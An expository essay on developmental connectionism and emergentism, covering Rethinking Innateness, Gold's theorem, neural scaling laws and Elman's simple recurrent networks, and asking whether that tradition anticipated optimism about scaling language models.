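# Developmental connectionism and emergentism as precursors of optimism about scaling AI

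## The dispute over inborn knowledge and the claim about scaling

Developmental connectionism is an approach to psychology that uses neural networks, computer models built from many simple connected units, to explain how children acquire knowledge. It developed in the late 1980s and the 1990s alongside emergentism, the view that cognitive structure arises from the interaction of learner, body and environment, none of which contains a full plan for it. Many researchers worked on both, including Elizabeth Bates and Jeffrey Elman at the University of California, San Diego. The main view they argued against was that children are born with knowledge of grammar.

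Language models, which learn to assign probabilities to text, now write grammatical prose with no grammar built in. That makes the older work look prophetic, and it invites a stronger claim, that the emergentists, who were arguing about how children learn, helped AI researchers to expect such results from machines.

### How a child learns a grammar

Almost all children speak the language of those around them by about age five, without lessons in grammar. Nativists attribute this to inborn knowledge, and hold that much knowledge specific to a domain such as grammar is inborn. Empiricists hold that people acquire such knowledge mostly from experience, through general learning mechanisms. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) describes the empiricist view as holding that children learn a language with the same abilities they use to learn that dogs like meat.

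The linguist Noam Chomsky gave nativism its modern form. *Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998) quotes him comparing the growth of language to "the development of a bodily organ" and calling a general theory of learning "dubious, unargued, and without any empirical support".

Chomsky's case against learning from statistics goes back further, to 1957, when he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. English speakers recognize at once that only the first is grammatical. But neither had plausibly ever occurred in English, so Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, trace generative linguistics, the school that describes language with formal rules, back to this argument. The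 argument works against a model that only counts the word sequences in its training data, but a model that groups words by how they are used can tell the two sentences apart, because two adjectives followed by a noun, a verb and an adverb form a familiar pattern even when those particular words have never appeared together.

The better-known nativist argument is that the input is too poor to determine a grammar. A child hears a finite sample of sentences, some of them incomplete or garbled, and many grammars fit that sample. Children still arrive at the right one. Nativists conclude that children must already know a good deal about which grammars are possible.

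Johnson sets out a sharper form of this, the "logical problem of language acquisition". A child learning English might adopt a grammar that allows every English sentence and also verb-first ones such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Every sentence the child hears fits this grammar, so if nobody tells the child that the extra sentences are wrong, nothing contradicts the mistake and the child should grow up with the larger language. Since children don't, nativists infer that something inborn keeps them from making the mistake or from getting stuck in it.

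A critic can deny either that what restrains the child is specific to language or that the child gets no evidence of error. The philosopher Jesse Prinz took the second approach, arguing that a child who constantly predicts what adults will say next, and finds that verb-first sentences never come, has indirect evidence against them. Johnson accepts that this kind of evidence can solve the logical problem. That concession is important for the later history because next-item prediction, the training of a network to predict the next letter, word or token in a sequence, supplies the same kind of evidence.

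### Gold's theorem

Many cognitive scientists believed that mathematics had settled the matter. In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a paper on what he called identification in the limit, and one of his motives, as *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) notes, was to formalise how children acquire language. His theorem rests on four assumptions:

- A language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner's task is to work out which language, from a given class of languages, it is receiving.
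- The data are a "text": sentences of the target language, one at a time, in any order and with repeats, such that every sentence turns up at least once. The learner never sees an ungrammatical string labelled as one.
- The learner is any procedure that takes the sentences so far and outputs a guess at the language.
- The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is right and never changes again. It must manage this for every language in the class and for every possible text, but it has no deadline.

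According to Gold's abstract, which the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reproduces, no learner can master even the class of regular languages, the simple patterns that a machine with a fixed memory can recognise, from example strings alone. With an "informant", who tells the learner whether each string belongs to the language, even the much richer class of context-sensitive languages becomes learnable.

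A toy case shows why. The alphabet has the single letter *a*. The first language contains only *a*, the second contains *a* and *aa*, the third adds *aaa*, and so on, while one infinite language contains every string of *a*'s. A learner sees only *a* until it settles on the first language, then *aa* as well until it settles on the second, then *aaa*, and so on. If it can identify each finite language, it will change its guess forever and never settle on the infinite language, even though the whole sequence is a valid text for that language. A learner that settles early on the infinite language will be wrong if the strings stop getting longer. The problem arises because the languages nest inside one another, and it disappears if the infinite one is removed. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts Gold's proof that a learner can identify any collection of finite languages from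 positive examples alone.

Nativists argue from the theorem that children could not learn a language from examples alone if their guesses could include any language. Children do learn, so nativists conclude that something limits their guesses and that it must be inborn.

Bates and colleagues answered that the theorem applies only to learning devices "wildly unlike any known nervous system". Johnson shows that this is a mistake. The theorem covers every learner, including one with biases, a limited memory or a habit of predicting the next word, so a neural network is no exception. Johnson also catches *Rethinking Innateness*, the 1996 book by Elman, Bates and four co-authors, describing a single language as unlearnable, when the notion applies only to classes of languages. (Any one language is trivially learnable, by a learner that always guesses it.)

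Johnson thinks the real weakness lies in the texts and the standard of success. Gold requires the learner to succeed on every possible ordering of sentences, including those designed to mislead, which no child has to do. But a child has to finish within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences on one estimate, and may end up with a language that is only close to that of its parents. Gold's standard is therefore harder than the child's task in some ways and easier in others, and meeting one does not imply meeting the other. The theorem also leaves open whether any limit on the learner's guesses is inborn. Johnson is right about the mathematics, so the emergentists used a bad argument to reach a defensible conclusion, that the theorem does not establish nativism.

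Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, showed more clearly how much learnability depends on the standard of success. They kept Gold's adversarial texts but required the learner only to produce new valid sentences, not to identify the language. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, though it may end up producing sentences from an ever narrower part of the language. Like Gold's result, theirs sets no deadline, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how much a child or a machine would need to hear.

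None of this explains how anyone learns a language. The computational linguist Alexander Clark (2015) grants that people have overstated the negative results, but points out that "not impossible" is not a scientific hypothesis and that the field needs positive accounts of how acquisition might happen. Connectionists thought they had the beginnings of such an account.

### Networks that learn from their errors

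A neural network consists of units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the strength of the connection, adds up the results, and becomes active if the total is high enough. The network's knowledge is stored in the connection strengths. Connectionism is the modelling of cognition with such networks, in which the strengths come from learning.

The early version, the perceptron of the 1950s, had one layer of input units connected directly to a layer of output units. Bates and Elman (2002) explain in *Connectionism and the Study of Change* that the trainer presents an example and compares the network's output with the right answer. Connections to correct output units stay the same, while connections to incorrect ones change in proportion to how much they contributed to the error. After many examples, the network often responds correctly to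 new inputs.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks cannot learn certain simple relations. The standard example is "A or B but not both". If A and B can each turn the output on alone, then together they activate it even more strongly, when it should be off. Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit becomes active only when A and B are both on, and it then suppresses the output. Units that are neither input nor output are called hidden units.

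But in 1969 nobody knew how to train networks with hidden units. Training examples give the correct value for each output unit but not for the hidden units. Minsky and Papert conjectured that there was no workable rule for working out how much each hidden unit contributed to an error, and most AI research moved elsewhere. Back-propagation, which became widely known in 1985 and 1986, proved them wrong. It measures the error at the output and works backwards through the network, calculating how much each connection contributed. It then adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error, in proportion to that contribution. Over thousands of repetitions, the hidden units come to respond to features of the input that no programmer chose.

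*Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group at the University of California, San Diego, brought these ideas into psychology. The group included Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the best-known figures in deep learning. Elman and Bates worked at the same university, and Elman soon built networks that learned by predicting the next word. Because the developmental work of the 1990s and much of modern AI both grew out of this research, it is hard to tell whether the developmental work influenced modern AI or the two are similar because of their shared origin.

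### Scaling optimism and the 2020 power law

Scaling optimism is the expectation that larger networks, more data and more computation will produce general competence without much built-in knowledge. It combines the forecast that prediction error will keep falling with the forecast that competence will grow as the error falls.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the forecast about measurement a formula. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web. The networks ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are roughly the connection strengths. The loss measures how poorly a network predicts: it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. With plenty of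 data, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* like this, where $N_c$ is a constant:

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, a cut of about 5%. Increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the loss by 16%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The returns are small, but the trend held over six orders of magnitude in model size.

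The network's shape hardly mattered by comparison. At a fixed size, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Empiricists will like that result, but it compares transformers only with other transformers, so it gives little evidence about how much structure a learner needs to start with. Kaplan and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether a lower loss brings better performance on useful tasks, and suggested that smooth improvement might conceal qualitative change.

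The 2020 formula has since been superseded. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that the trend must eventually level off, because language is partly unpredictable and no predictor can change that. The 2022 Chinchilla study, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, added a term for the error that remains, alongside separate terms for model size and data. It also changed how additional computation should be divided between the two. For ten times the computation, the 2020 exponents imply about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data, while Chinchilla's imply about 3.2 times each. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the gap to the 2020 study's use of small networks and its exclusion of the parameters that encode the vocabulary.

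The floor also means that doubling a model's size cuts the loss by a smaller percentage as models grow. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit of the Chinchilla equation and re-estimated its constants. With their constants, doubling the parameters of a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text cuts the loss by about 3%. For a model a hundred times larger with a hundred times the text, the cut is under 1%. Researchers are still revising the equation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, find that it mispredicts when model size and data are far out of balance, and they reduce the error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 by adding one exponent that lets the two interact. The finding that loss falls predictably with scale has lasted, but the 5% figure has not.

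### Three versions of the historical claim

The historical hypothesis is that the emergentism of the 1990s prepared some researchers to expect that learning from rich data would produce general competence. This hypothesis can mean at least three things.

Calling emergentism a precursor can mean that it caused the expectation. On this reading, some researchers came to believe in scale because they had read or worked with the emergentists, and would not have believed in it otherwise. The best evidence would be documents from before the scaling results in which an AI researcher draws this conclusion from the developmental work. Memories offered after language models succeeded would be weaker evidence. Kaplan and colleagues provide no support for this reading. Their survey of related work covers earlier learning curves, statistics and image recognition, but not developmental psychology. However,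 a technical paper might well omit such an influence.

A weaker version is that emergentism made the expectation that scaling would work easier to accept. On this account, researchers got the idea from experiments or from the falling price of computation, and the emergentists had already weakened the standard objection that language needs inborn rules. If so, some people should cite the developmental work in defence of a view they already held, and researchers with a background in that work should have changed their minds sooner than colleagues who saw the same results.

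Emergentism and optimism about scaling could also have come from a common source, most obviously the 1986 research programme. This explanation is more likely if the optimists had direct ties to that programme and knew little about child development, or if some of them held their expectation about scaling before the emergentists published. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence here. Kaplan and colleagues use the phrase "more is different", which sounds emergentist, but it is the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and Bates and colleagues also borrowed from the physics of nonlinear systems.

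Different researchers may fit different versions. Any version also has to account for the people who knew the developmental work well and drew the opposite conclusion. Nick Chater and colleagues, who supported statistical learning, wrote in 2006 that connectionist simulations of language "often scale poorly". Futrell and Mahowald quote this remark and also call connectionism the most important forerunner of modern language models.

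## The theory: what Rethinking Innateness argued

The emergentists set out their position most fully in *Rethinking Innateness*, the 1996 book that Elman and Bates wrote with Mark Johnson, Annette Karmiloff-Smith, Domenico Parisi and Kim Plunkett. "We are not empiricists," they wrote. They thought the blank-slate approach was doomed to fail, although critics often took connectionism for a return to it, as did some supporters. Elman (1999) repeated that biology plays a crucial role in making language possible.

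*Rethinking Innateness* accepted that children are born with a particular kind of brain, which develops on a particular timetable. But it denied that they are born with knowledge itself, such as knowledge of grammar, so its view of knowledge was close to empiricism.

### Emergent form

In their 1998 summary of the book, Bates and colleagues distinguish two ways in which genes and environment might interact. They might simply mix, as black and white make grey, or they might produce something that resembles neither, which the authors call emergent form. A soap bubble is round because a sphere holds a given volume with the least surface. Nothing in the soap, the water or the child blowing the bubble specifies a sphere. Likewise, the authors argue, honeycomb cells are hexagonal because that is the stable way to pack circles together, and no bee needs a plan of a hexagon. (Biologists still disagree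 about how much the bees themselves shape the cells.)

Grammar might arise in the same way. Meanings have many dimensions, but people have to speak one sound after another. On this view, grammars are the workable ways of turning meanings into a sequence of sounds, given the limits of human memory, perception and articulation. All speakers face this problem, so their languages would resemble one another even if no gene specified the resemblance.

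The idea goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that what is inevitable does not have to be innate. Bates and colleagues admit that such metaphors had never amounted to a convincing theory of cognition, and that Piaget spent six decades looking for a formal version without finding one. They thought neural networks could supply it, because a network with hidden units can reach solutions that are not contained in its initial wiring or in any single training example.

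The analogy has a gap, because anyone with the right mathematics can derive the sphere, but nobody had derived a rule of grammar from the problem of turning meaning into sound. The philosopher Jerry Fodor complained that the book did not show, even in outline, how its approach would explain an actual linguistic universal. The psychologist Nick Ellis quotes the remark in a 1999 discussion of the book in the *Journal of Child Language*. The best example in *Rethinking Innateness* came from vision. Networks that have to recover three-dimensional shapes from flat images develop units that respond to lines at particular angles, much like cells in a cat's visual cortex, although no one would have predicted this from the task. This shows that a peculiar structure can emerge without being built in, but line detectors are far simpler than grammar, so Fodor's objection was fair.

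### Three levels of innateness

*Rethinking Innateness* was most useful for asking what "innate" would mean physically. It sorts inborn constraints into three levels by how much information the genes would have to supply. Representational innateness, which needs the most, would consist of ready-made patterns of connections between neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Architectural innateness concerns how the learner is built, and chronotopic innateness concerns when events in development happen.

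| Level | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Detailed connections between cortical neurons, fixed before experience | Connection strengths set before training |
| Architectural: basic units | Types of neuron, their firing thresholds and chemical transmitters | How units respond to input; the learning rule and its speed |
| Architectural: local layout | Number and thickness of layers, density of cells, feedback circuits | Number of layers, units per layer, feedback connections |
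| Architectural: global layout | Pathways between brain regions and to the senses and muscles | Connections between separate sub-networks |
| Chronotopic | Timing of cell division, of the growth and pruning of synapses, and of each sense's development | Order of the training data, schedule for adding units, changes in learning speed |

For the network that has to learn "A or B but not both", including a hidden unit is an architectural decision. Setting the network's connection strengths so that it answers correctly before training would give it innate representations. Showing it some examples before others would be a constraint on timing.

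*Rethinking Innateness* reserves the word "knowledge" for representations, and it doesn't count knowledge as innate just because an architecture makes it almost certain to develop. The linguist Stephen Crain had argued that some knowledge of grammar is itself innate. In "He danced while the Ninja Turtle ate pizza", "he" cannot be the turtle, and Crain held that children must be born with a constraint that rules out this reading, because nothing they hear would teach it. The book replies that such a detailed constraint would require genes to specify wiring at the level of individual synapses. Steven Pinker, a leading nativist, had also located innate grammar in the brain's "microcircuitry", and Bates and colleagues agree that it would have to be there.

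*Rethinking Innateness* argues that genes do not set the fine wiring of the cortex, and so rejects representational innateness. The book describes this as perhaps its most controversial position. Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998), in *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?*, accept that genes do set such wiring in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm whose neurons connect in much the same way in every individual.

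That paper answers four reviewers in the journal *Mind & Language*. One of them, the philosopher Andy Clark, objected that representation and architecture lie on a continuum. He asked why a brain feature that evolution favoured because it helps with language shouldn't be called language-specific, even if it helps with other things too. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reply that having the tools to discover something differs from already knowing it. A network with feedback connections is well suited to sequences of any kind, and it becomes specialised for language only by processing language. They concede that the distinction would blur if a network's design drove its connections to the same final state whatever it experienced, because the environment would then be a mere trigger. They knew of no cortical system for cognition that worked this way.

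Clark was right that the difference is one of degree, since every architecture makes some things easier to learn than others. But this also suggests a practical test, changing the input to see how much the outcome changes.

Other connectionists thought *Rethinking Innateness* had reintroduced innate knowledge. In *Learning, Development, and Nativism*, Sirois and Shultz (1999) pointed out that a network with a fixed layout can learn only what that layout can represent. If evolution has to provide a suitable layout for each task, it has to anticipate the task, which they thought amounted to innate representation. The brain might instead contain so many networks that a suitable one is always available, but they considered this too wasteful. They preferred networks that grow, such as one that learns "A or B but not both" by adding the hidden unit it needs once its error stops falling.

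This criticism works well against small networks whose designers chose the number of hidden units to suit the problem. It is weaker when the same layout can learn unrelated tasks, and Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues say that their network for the English past tense could equally have learned to balance beams. Sirois and Shultz thought the extravagance implausible in a brain, but it has proved practical in today's language models, which also have fixed layouts and use a single layout for many tasks.

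### Why special abilities need not be inborn

Much of the case for inborn grammar rested on the claims that language is unlike other abilities (domain specificity), that only humans have it (species specificity), and that it depends on particular parts of the brain (localisation). *Rethinking Innateness* accepted all three, with qualifications about localisation, but denied that they show language is innate.

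Mental representations can be specific to one domain whether they are learned or inherited, so their domain specificity doesn't show where they came from. Turkish case endings, as Bates and colleagues put it, look nothing like chess or birdsong but a lot like Hungarian case endings. Anyone who speaks Turkish must therefore have mental representations specific to language. The relevant question is whether a general mechanism could have learned them.

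*Rethinking Innateness* rejects the idea that an inherited disorder in a London family, known as the KE family, is evidence of a gene for grammar. Newspapers took up that idea soon after the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported in 1990 that the disorder seemed to affect only regular grammatical endings, such as the "-ed" in "walked". Bates and colleagues compare inferring a grammar gene from the disorder to concluding from tennis elbow that the elbow is a tennis processor. The book also points out that the past-tense evidence came from four verbs, two regular and two irregular. In fuller tests published in 1995, the affected relatives did worse than the unaffected ones on all but one of 13 language tests, and had as much trouble with irregular endings as with regular ones. They also scored about 20 points lower on both verbal and nonverbal IQ, and had serious trouble moving their mouths and tongues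 on request.

Later genetic research supported *Rethinking Innateness*. In 2001 researchers traced the family's disorder to a mutation in FOXP2, a gene that regulates other genes. Many animals have a version of it, and it is active in the lungs as well as the brain. The most famous candidate for a gene that affects only grammar therefore affects more than grammar, though such a gene could still exist.

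The fact that only humans have language doesn't show that they have an inborn faculty for it. Only humans play chess or ice hockey, and nobody proposes an inborn faculty for either. All normal humans learn language, while many never learn chess, but a universal skill could still come from general changes to the primate brain, such as a larger frontal cortex and more direct control of the mouth. Bates and colleagues note that embryonic rats also have direct connections from cortex to periphery, but lose them before using them.

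A function can be localised in the brain without being innate. Brain scans have found areas that respond to real words and to nonsense words with plausible English spelling, but not to words that break English spelling rules. Evolution cannot have prepared a circuit for English spelling, so experience must have produced the specialised area. Knowledge supplied by genes, however, would have to be located somewhere in the brain, which is why Bates and colleagues call evidence that cortex can change its function "devastating" to representational nativism.

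These arguments remove some bad reasons for believing in innate grammar, but grammar could still be innate. *Rethinking Innateness* argued that it isn't, based on the capacity of the genome and the behaviour of developing brains.

### Counting genes and synapses

Bates and colleagues ask how about $10^6$ genes could control $10^{14}$ synapses, or 100 million synapses per gene. They add that at most 20–30% of genes help to build the nervous system, and that humans share about 98% of their genes with their nearest primate relatives. They also cite the philosopher Paul Churchland's calculation that if each synapse could have any of ten strengths, the brain would have more possible states than the universe has particles. Bates and Elman repeated the argument in 2002, but gave the number of genes as "fewer than" a million.

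The gene count was far too high. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes it 5 billion synapses per gene. That seems to make the argument fifty times stronger, but genes are the wrong thing to count, because a gene holds much more than one yes-or-no choice. A better measure is the information in the whole genome. It has about 3.1 billion positions, each filled by one of four chemical letters, so each position holds two bits:

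$$3.1\times10^{9}\times 2\approx 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits},\qquad \frac{10^{14}\ \text{synapses}}{6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}}\approx 16{,}000\ \text{synapses per bit}$$

A list of the brain's connections would need about 37 bits per synapse just to identify the receiving neuron, because the brain has roughly $10^{11}$ neurons. The full list would be about 600,000 times the size of the genome, even without the connection strengths. The genome therefore cannot contain such a list, whichever gene count one uses.

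But the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004) that innate knowledge does not require a wiring list, because genes encode procedures for growing a brain. Each gene has a region that controls when and where it becomes active, so the same gene can help build many structures, and one gene can set off others. Marcus compared the genome to a compressed file from which a computer can reconstruct a large picture. A short instruction such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" can produce billions of synapses if every cell follows it.

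The development of other organs supports Marcus's argument. According to Sirois and Shultz, *Rethinking Innateness* itself holds that human DNA has too little capacity to specify the position of every cell, so development has to rely on shortcuts. Nobody concludes from this that the liver is a product of learning. If genes can direct the growth of a liver without specifying where each cell goes, a shortage of genes cannot by itself rule out an inborn grammar.

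Some of the argument survives, because compression only helps with patterns that have a short description, and most possible wiring patterns have none. Six billion bits can pick out at most $2^{6\times10^9}$ brains, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Genes cannot specify arbitrary detail across the whole cortex, so experience or chance has to determine most of it. But a grammar might be small. A thousand principles of a thousand bits each would take up a million bits, less than 0.02% of the genome. Even if only 2% of the sequence separates humans from chimpanzees, that leaves about 120 million bits, far more than such a grammar would need.

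Bates and colleagues anticipate this reply. They acknowledge that innate knowledge might occupy only a fraction of the brain's possible states, and they turn to brain development for a better argument. Because of the counting argument, nativists still need to describe a growth procedure that would produce the wiring for a grammar. Both sides accept that such procedures build the brain's architecture, but they disagree about whether the procedures can also build knowledge.

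### Rewired and transplanted cortex

Several experiments in the 1980s and 1990s found that a piece of cortex can change its function when its input changes, which is evidence against the idea that genes fix what each piece represents. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of young ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex, which then developed a map of the visual field. Other researchers moved pieces of cortex from one region of a developing rodent brain to another, and the pieces took on representations suited to their new location.

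Later work confirmed the main result and found limits to it. In 2000 Sur's group reported that cells in the rewired auditory cortex were arranged by the angle of the lines they responded to most strongly, as in visual cortex, but less neatly. In a companion study the ferrets treated signals arriving by this route as light rather than sound, though they saw less sharply through it. Some limits were already known in the 1990s. Bates and colleagues report that touch cortex moved to a visual area develops visual maps but keeps the chemistry of its original location. They write that "the game is rigged from the beginning" because regions differ in ways that suit them to different tasks.

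Genes turned out to shape much of the brain's early structure. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove altered the distribution of a single growth signal in the cortex of embryonic mice. This shifted the boundaries between cortical areas and could produce a partial second map of the body. In 2000 Matthijs Verhage and colleagues found that mice whose neurons could not release chemical transmitters still had largely normal brain structure at birth, although many of the neurons then died. These findings fit the claim in *Rethinking Innateness* that architecture is innate, but they also show how far development can go without signals from the senses.

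Another difficulty is that neural activity can occur without experience. *Rethinking Innateness* stresses that cortical wiring depends on neural activity. But before an animal's eyes open, its retina produces waves of activity on its own, and these help organise the visual system. Genes could therefore influence fine wiring indirectly, by arranging the activity that shapes it.

The philosopher Richard Samuels, another of the *Mind & Language* reviewers, had a more basic objection. Moving a piece of cortex shows that the piece doesn't contain innate knowledge, but the whole animal might still be built to develop that knowledge in any normal environment, wherever the tissue for it came from. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reply that this "organism nativism" is too vague to be useful unless someone explains how genes lead to the knowledge and what counts as a normal environment. Their demand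 is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Samuels's logical point. The experiments concern sight, hearing and touch in animals, and they don't show whether a child would develop the same grammatical constraints from very different input.

### Language after early brain injury

The closest human evidence comes from children who suffer brain damage very early in life. In over 95% of normal adults, speaking depends heavily on the left hemisphere, and damage to certain areas there can cause permanent loss of language. Infants with similar injuries usually develop language in the normal range.

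*Rethinking Innateness* acknowledges, however, that the newborn brain is not uniform. Bates and colleagues report that children with damage to the left temporal region, at the side of the brain, are slower than others to develop spoken vocabulary and grammar, though not comprehension. The difference is no longer detectable by age seven. The book adds that the pattern differs from the one in adults. In young children, comprehension problems are associated with damage to the right side of the brain, and the left temporal injuries that delay vocabulary also delay grammar, so there is no sign of a separate site for grammar.

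*Rethinking Innateness* suggests that language normally settles on the left because the left temporal region starts out good at picking up fine perceptual detail, which speech requires. Damage to that region also affects how children process detail in visual patterns, which supports this explanation. If the region is damaged, others can take over language, though more slowly at first. This is an example of architectural innateness, in which a general bias usually leads to the same specialised result.

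More recent evidence also shows recovery after early brain injury, but suggests that language can move only to a narrow range of places. In 2022 Elissa Newport and colleagues reported on adolescents and young adults who had suffered strokes around birth in the left-hemisphere areas that normally process sentences. They understood sentences as well as their healthy siblings did, though they did worse on some tasks unrelated to language. In almost all of them, sentence processing had moved to the mirror-image region of the right hemisphere. Nativists can take this to mean that the inborn plan for language covers both hemispheres. Emergentists can answer that this region has a similar structure and similar connections, so a general learning mechanism would be likely to use it for language. The recovery shows that language can do without the left-hemisphere areas it normally uses, but it does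 not settle which explanation is right.

### What the reviewers objected to

The longest published exchange about the book began in 1999 with a review essay by the linguist Matthew Rispoli. He praised the book for demanding precise theories and for showing that an apparent developmental stage can hide continuous change, but he thought its treatment of grammar was thin. The simulations covered little beyond word classes, agreement and the past tense, while children also have to master questions, negation, pronouns and much else.

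The more serious complaint was that the networks succeeded largely because of the input the modellers chose. One of Elman's simulations left out words like "smell", which can be either a noun or a verb. The past-tense networks received each verb paired with its past form, so they never had to learn which form means "past". Plunkett, Elman and Bates replied that a good model, like a good experiment, leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the hypothesis. They said Elman's network would handle "smell" in the same way as other words, because it received every word as an arbitrary code and could use only the word's position among other words. They also argued that extra information often makes learning easier.

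They had a good answer about nouns and verbs. Nick Chater and Martin Redington, who also took part in the discussion, had grouped the words in real transcripts of adult speech by the two words on either side, and the groups largely matched the standard word classes. The reply about the past tense was weaker, because a model that starts with the right pairs can show how a child might learn the endings but not how the child finds the pairs.

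*Rethinking Innateness* also mishandled a question about age and language learning. Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport had tested the English grammar of immigrants to the United States. Scores fell steadily with age at arrival among those who arrived by about age 15 (a correlation of −0.87), but were almost unrelated to it among later arrivals (−0.16). This looks like a critical period for language, but *Rethinking Innateness* fitted one smooth curve to all the data and argued that it explained more of the variation than two separate lines. The figure for the two lines was the average of the share of variation that each explained within its own group. With these correlations, the shares would be 76% and 3%, which average about 39%.

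The psychologist Virginia Valian objected that this is the wrong calculation, and that the authors should have added up the squared distance of every point from its own line. They replied that adding the two percentages together can give an impossible total of more than 100%. That is true, but Valian had not proposed adding them. Her method is the standard one, but it doesn't establish a critical period either, because two separate lines have more freedom to fit the data than one.

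Rispoli also feared that the book would deepen the hostility between the two camps. Elman and his co-authors said they wanted the opposite, but they did not help matters by calling one of the linguist David Lightfoot's beliefs "quite simply, silly" in their reply in *Mind & Language*. Lightfoot had said that nativist linguists already accept an interaction between genes and environment. They answered that an environment that merely triggers a ready-made grammar contributes nothing to its structure. The disagreement is substantive, and their definitions make it easier to see.

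The most important criticism for the later history of AI came from people sympathetic to the project. Hahn (1999), in *Language acquisition also needs non-connectionist models*, agreed that psychologists should eventually explain language in terms of neural mechanisms. But she objected that the networks of the time had no obvious way to represent sentence structure, realistic meanings or the context of a conversation, and that problems of scale often restricted them to small datasets. Hahn found this especially worrying for a theory that relies on structure in the input, because a small sample may distort that structure. Chater and Redington reported that the performance of Elman's type of network fell steeply as its vocabulary grew. Plunkett, Elman and Bates answered that they had never called connectionism the only suitable tool, but this did not address the problem of scale.

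*Rethinking Innateness* mentions scaling in connection with AI, but in a different sense. It describes development as nature's solution to the "scaling problem", meaning that a long childhood lets a small genetic specification grow into complex behaviour. Chater and Redington thought that children might have better learning methods, additional information such as intonation and meaning, or inborn constraints. Hahn recommended trying other kinds of model. None of them proposed making the networks much larger.

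## Simulations: networks that learned by predicting the next item

Most of the networks that critics called too small for real language shared a design that Elman introduced in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Speech arrives one sound after another, so a listener needs memory, which an ordinary network lacks. Earlier modellers usually handled this by presenting a whole sequence at once, with a separate bank of input units for each position. Elman objected that something has to store the sequence until it is complete, and that the number of banks limits its length. He also pointed out that a pattern activates mostly different units if it starts two places later. For example, a person sees 011100000 and 000111000 as the same pattern in different places, but they share only one active unit.

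### How a simple recurrent network works

Elman's solution was to use the network's own previous state as its memory. A simple recurrent network has input, hidden and output units, plus a set of context units that hold a copy of the hidden units' last activity. (Michael Jordan had built a similar network in 1986, but it fed back its output.) Each step runs as follows:

- The current item, such as a letter or a word, activates the input units.
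- The input units and the context units together activate the hidden units.
- The hidden units activate the output units, whose pattern is the prediction of the next item.
- The next item arrives, and back-propagation adjusts the connections to reduce the difference between it and the prediction.
- The program copies the hidden units' activity into the context units, and the cycle starts again.

In symbols, leaving out the constants that set each unit's baseline:

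$$h_t=\sigma(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=\sigma(Vh_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current item, $h_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. $W$, $U$ and $V$ are tables of connection strengths, and $\sigma$ squeezes each unit's total into the range from 0 to 1. The term $h_{t-1}$ is the copied hidden state. The copying connections always have a strength of exactly 1, so training changes only $W$, $U$ and $V$. It does so to reduce the squared error, added up over the output units:

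$$E_t=\sum_i\,(x_{t+1,i}-y_{t,i})^2$$

The target for each prediction is the next item in the sequence, so nobody has to label the data. Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so $h_t$ can retain information about much earlier items. But the error signal stops at the context units, which hold a copy of the previous state, so training can improve how the network uses that state but doesn't calculate how the state itself should have been different.

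### Where the error rises and falls

Elman's clearest demonstration used a stream of syllables. He arranged 1,000 consonants, each a *b*, *d* or *g*, in random order, then replaced each *b* with *ba*, *d* with *dii* and *g* with *guuu* to produce sequences such as *diibaguuuba*. He trained a network with 20 hidden units on 200 passes through the stream, then tested it on a new stream made in the same way.

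| Current letter | Next letter | Error |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | always *i* | low |
| first *i* | always *i* | low |
| second *i* | *b*, *d* or *g* | high |
| *b* | always *a* | low |
| *a* | *b*, *d* or *g* | high |
| *g*, first *u* or second *u* | always *u* | low |
| third *u* | *b*, *d* or *g* | high |

The two *i*'s are identical as inputs, but different letters follow them. A network without context units could not tell them apart.

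Even where its error was high, the network had learned to predict when a consonant would come, though not which one. Elman coded each letter by six yes-or-no features, loosely based on how speakers make sounds. All three consonants have the same values on four of these, but only *d* is "high" and only *g* is "back". At the end of a syllable, the best possible output therefore has the exact values for those four features and 1/3 for each of the other two. That leaves an average squared error of 2/9 on each of these two, or about 0.44 in total. Elman's results fit this pattern. The error on the feature "consonant" stayed low throughout, while the error on "high" jumped whenever a consonant was due.

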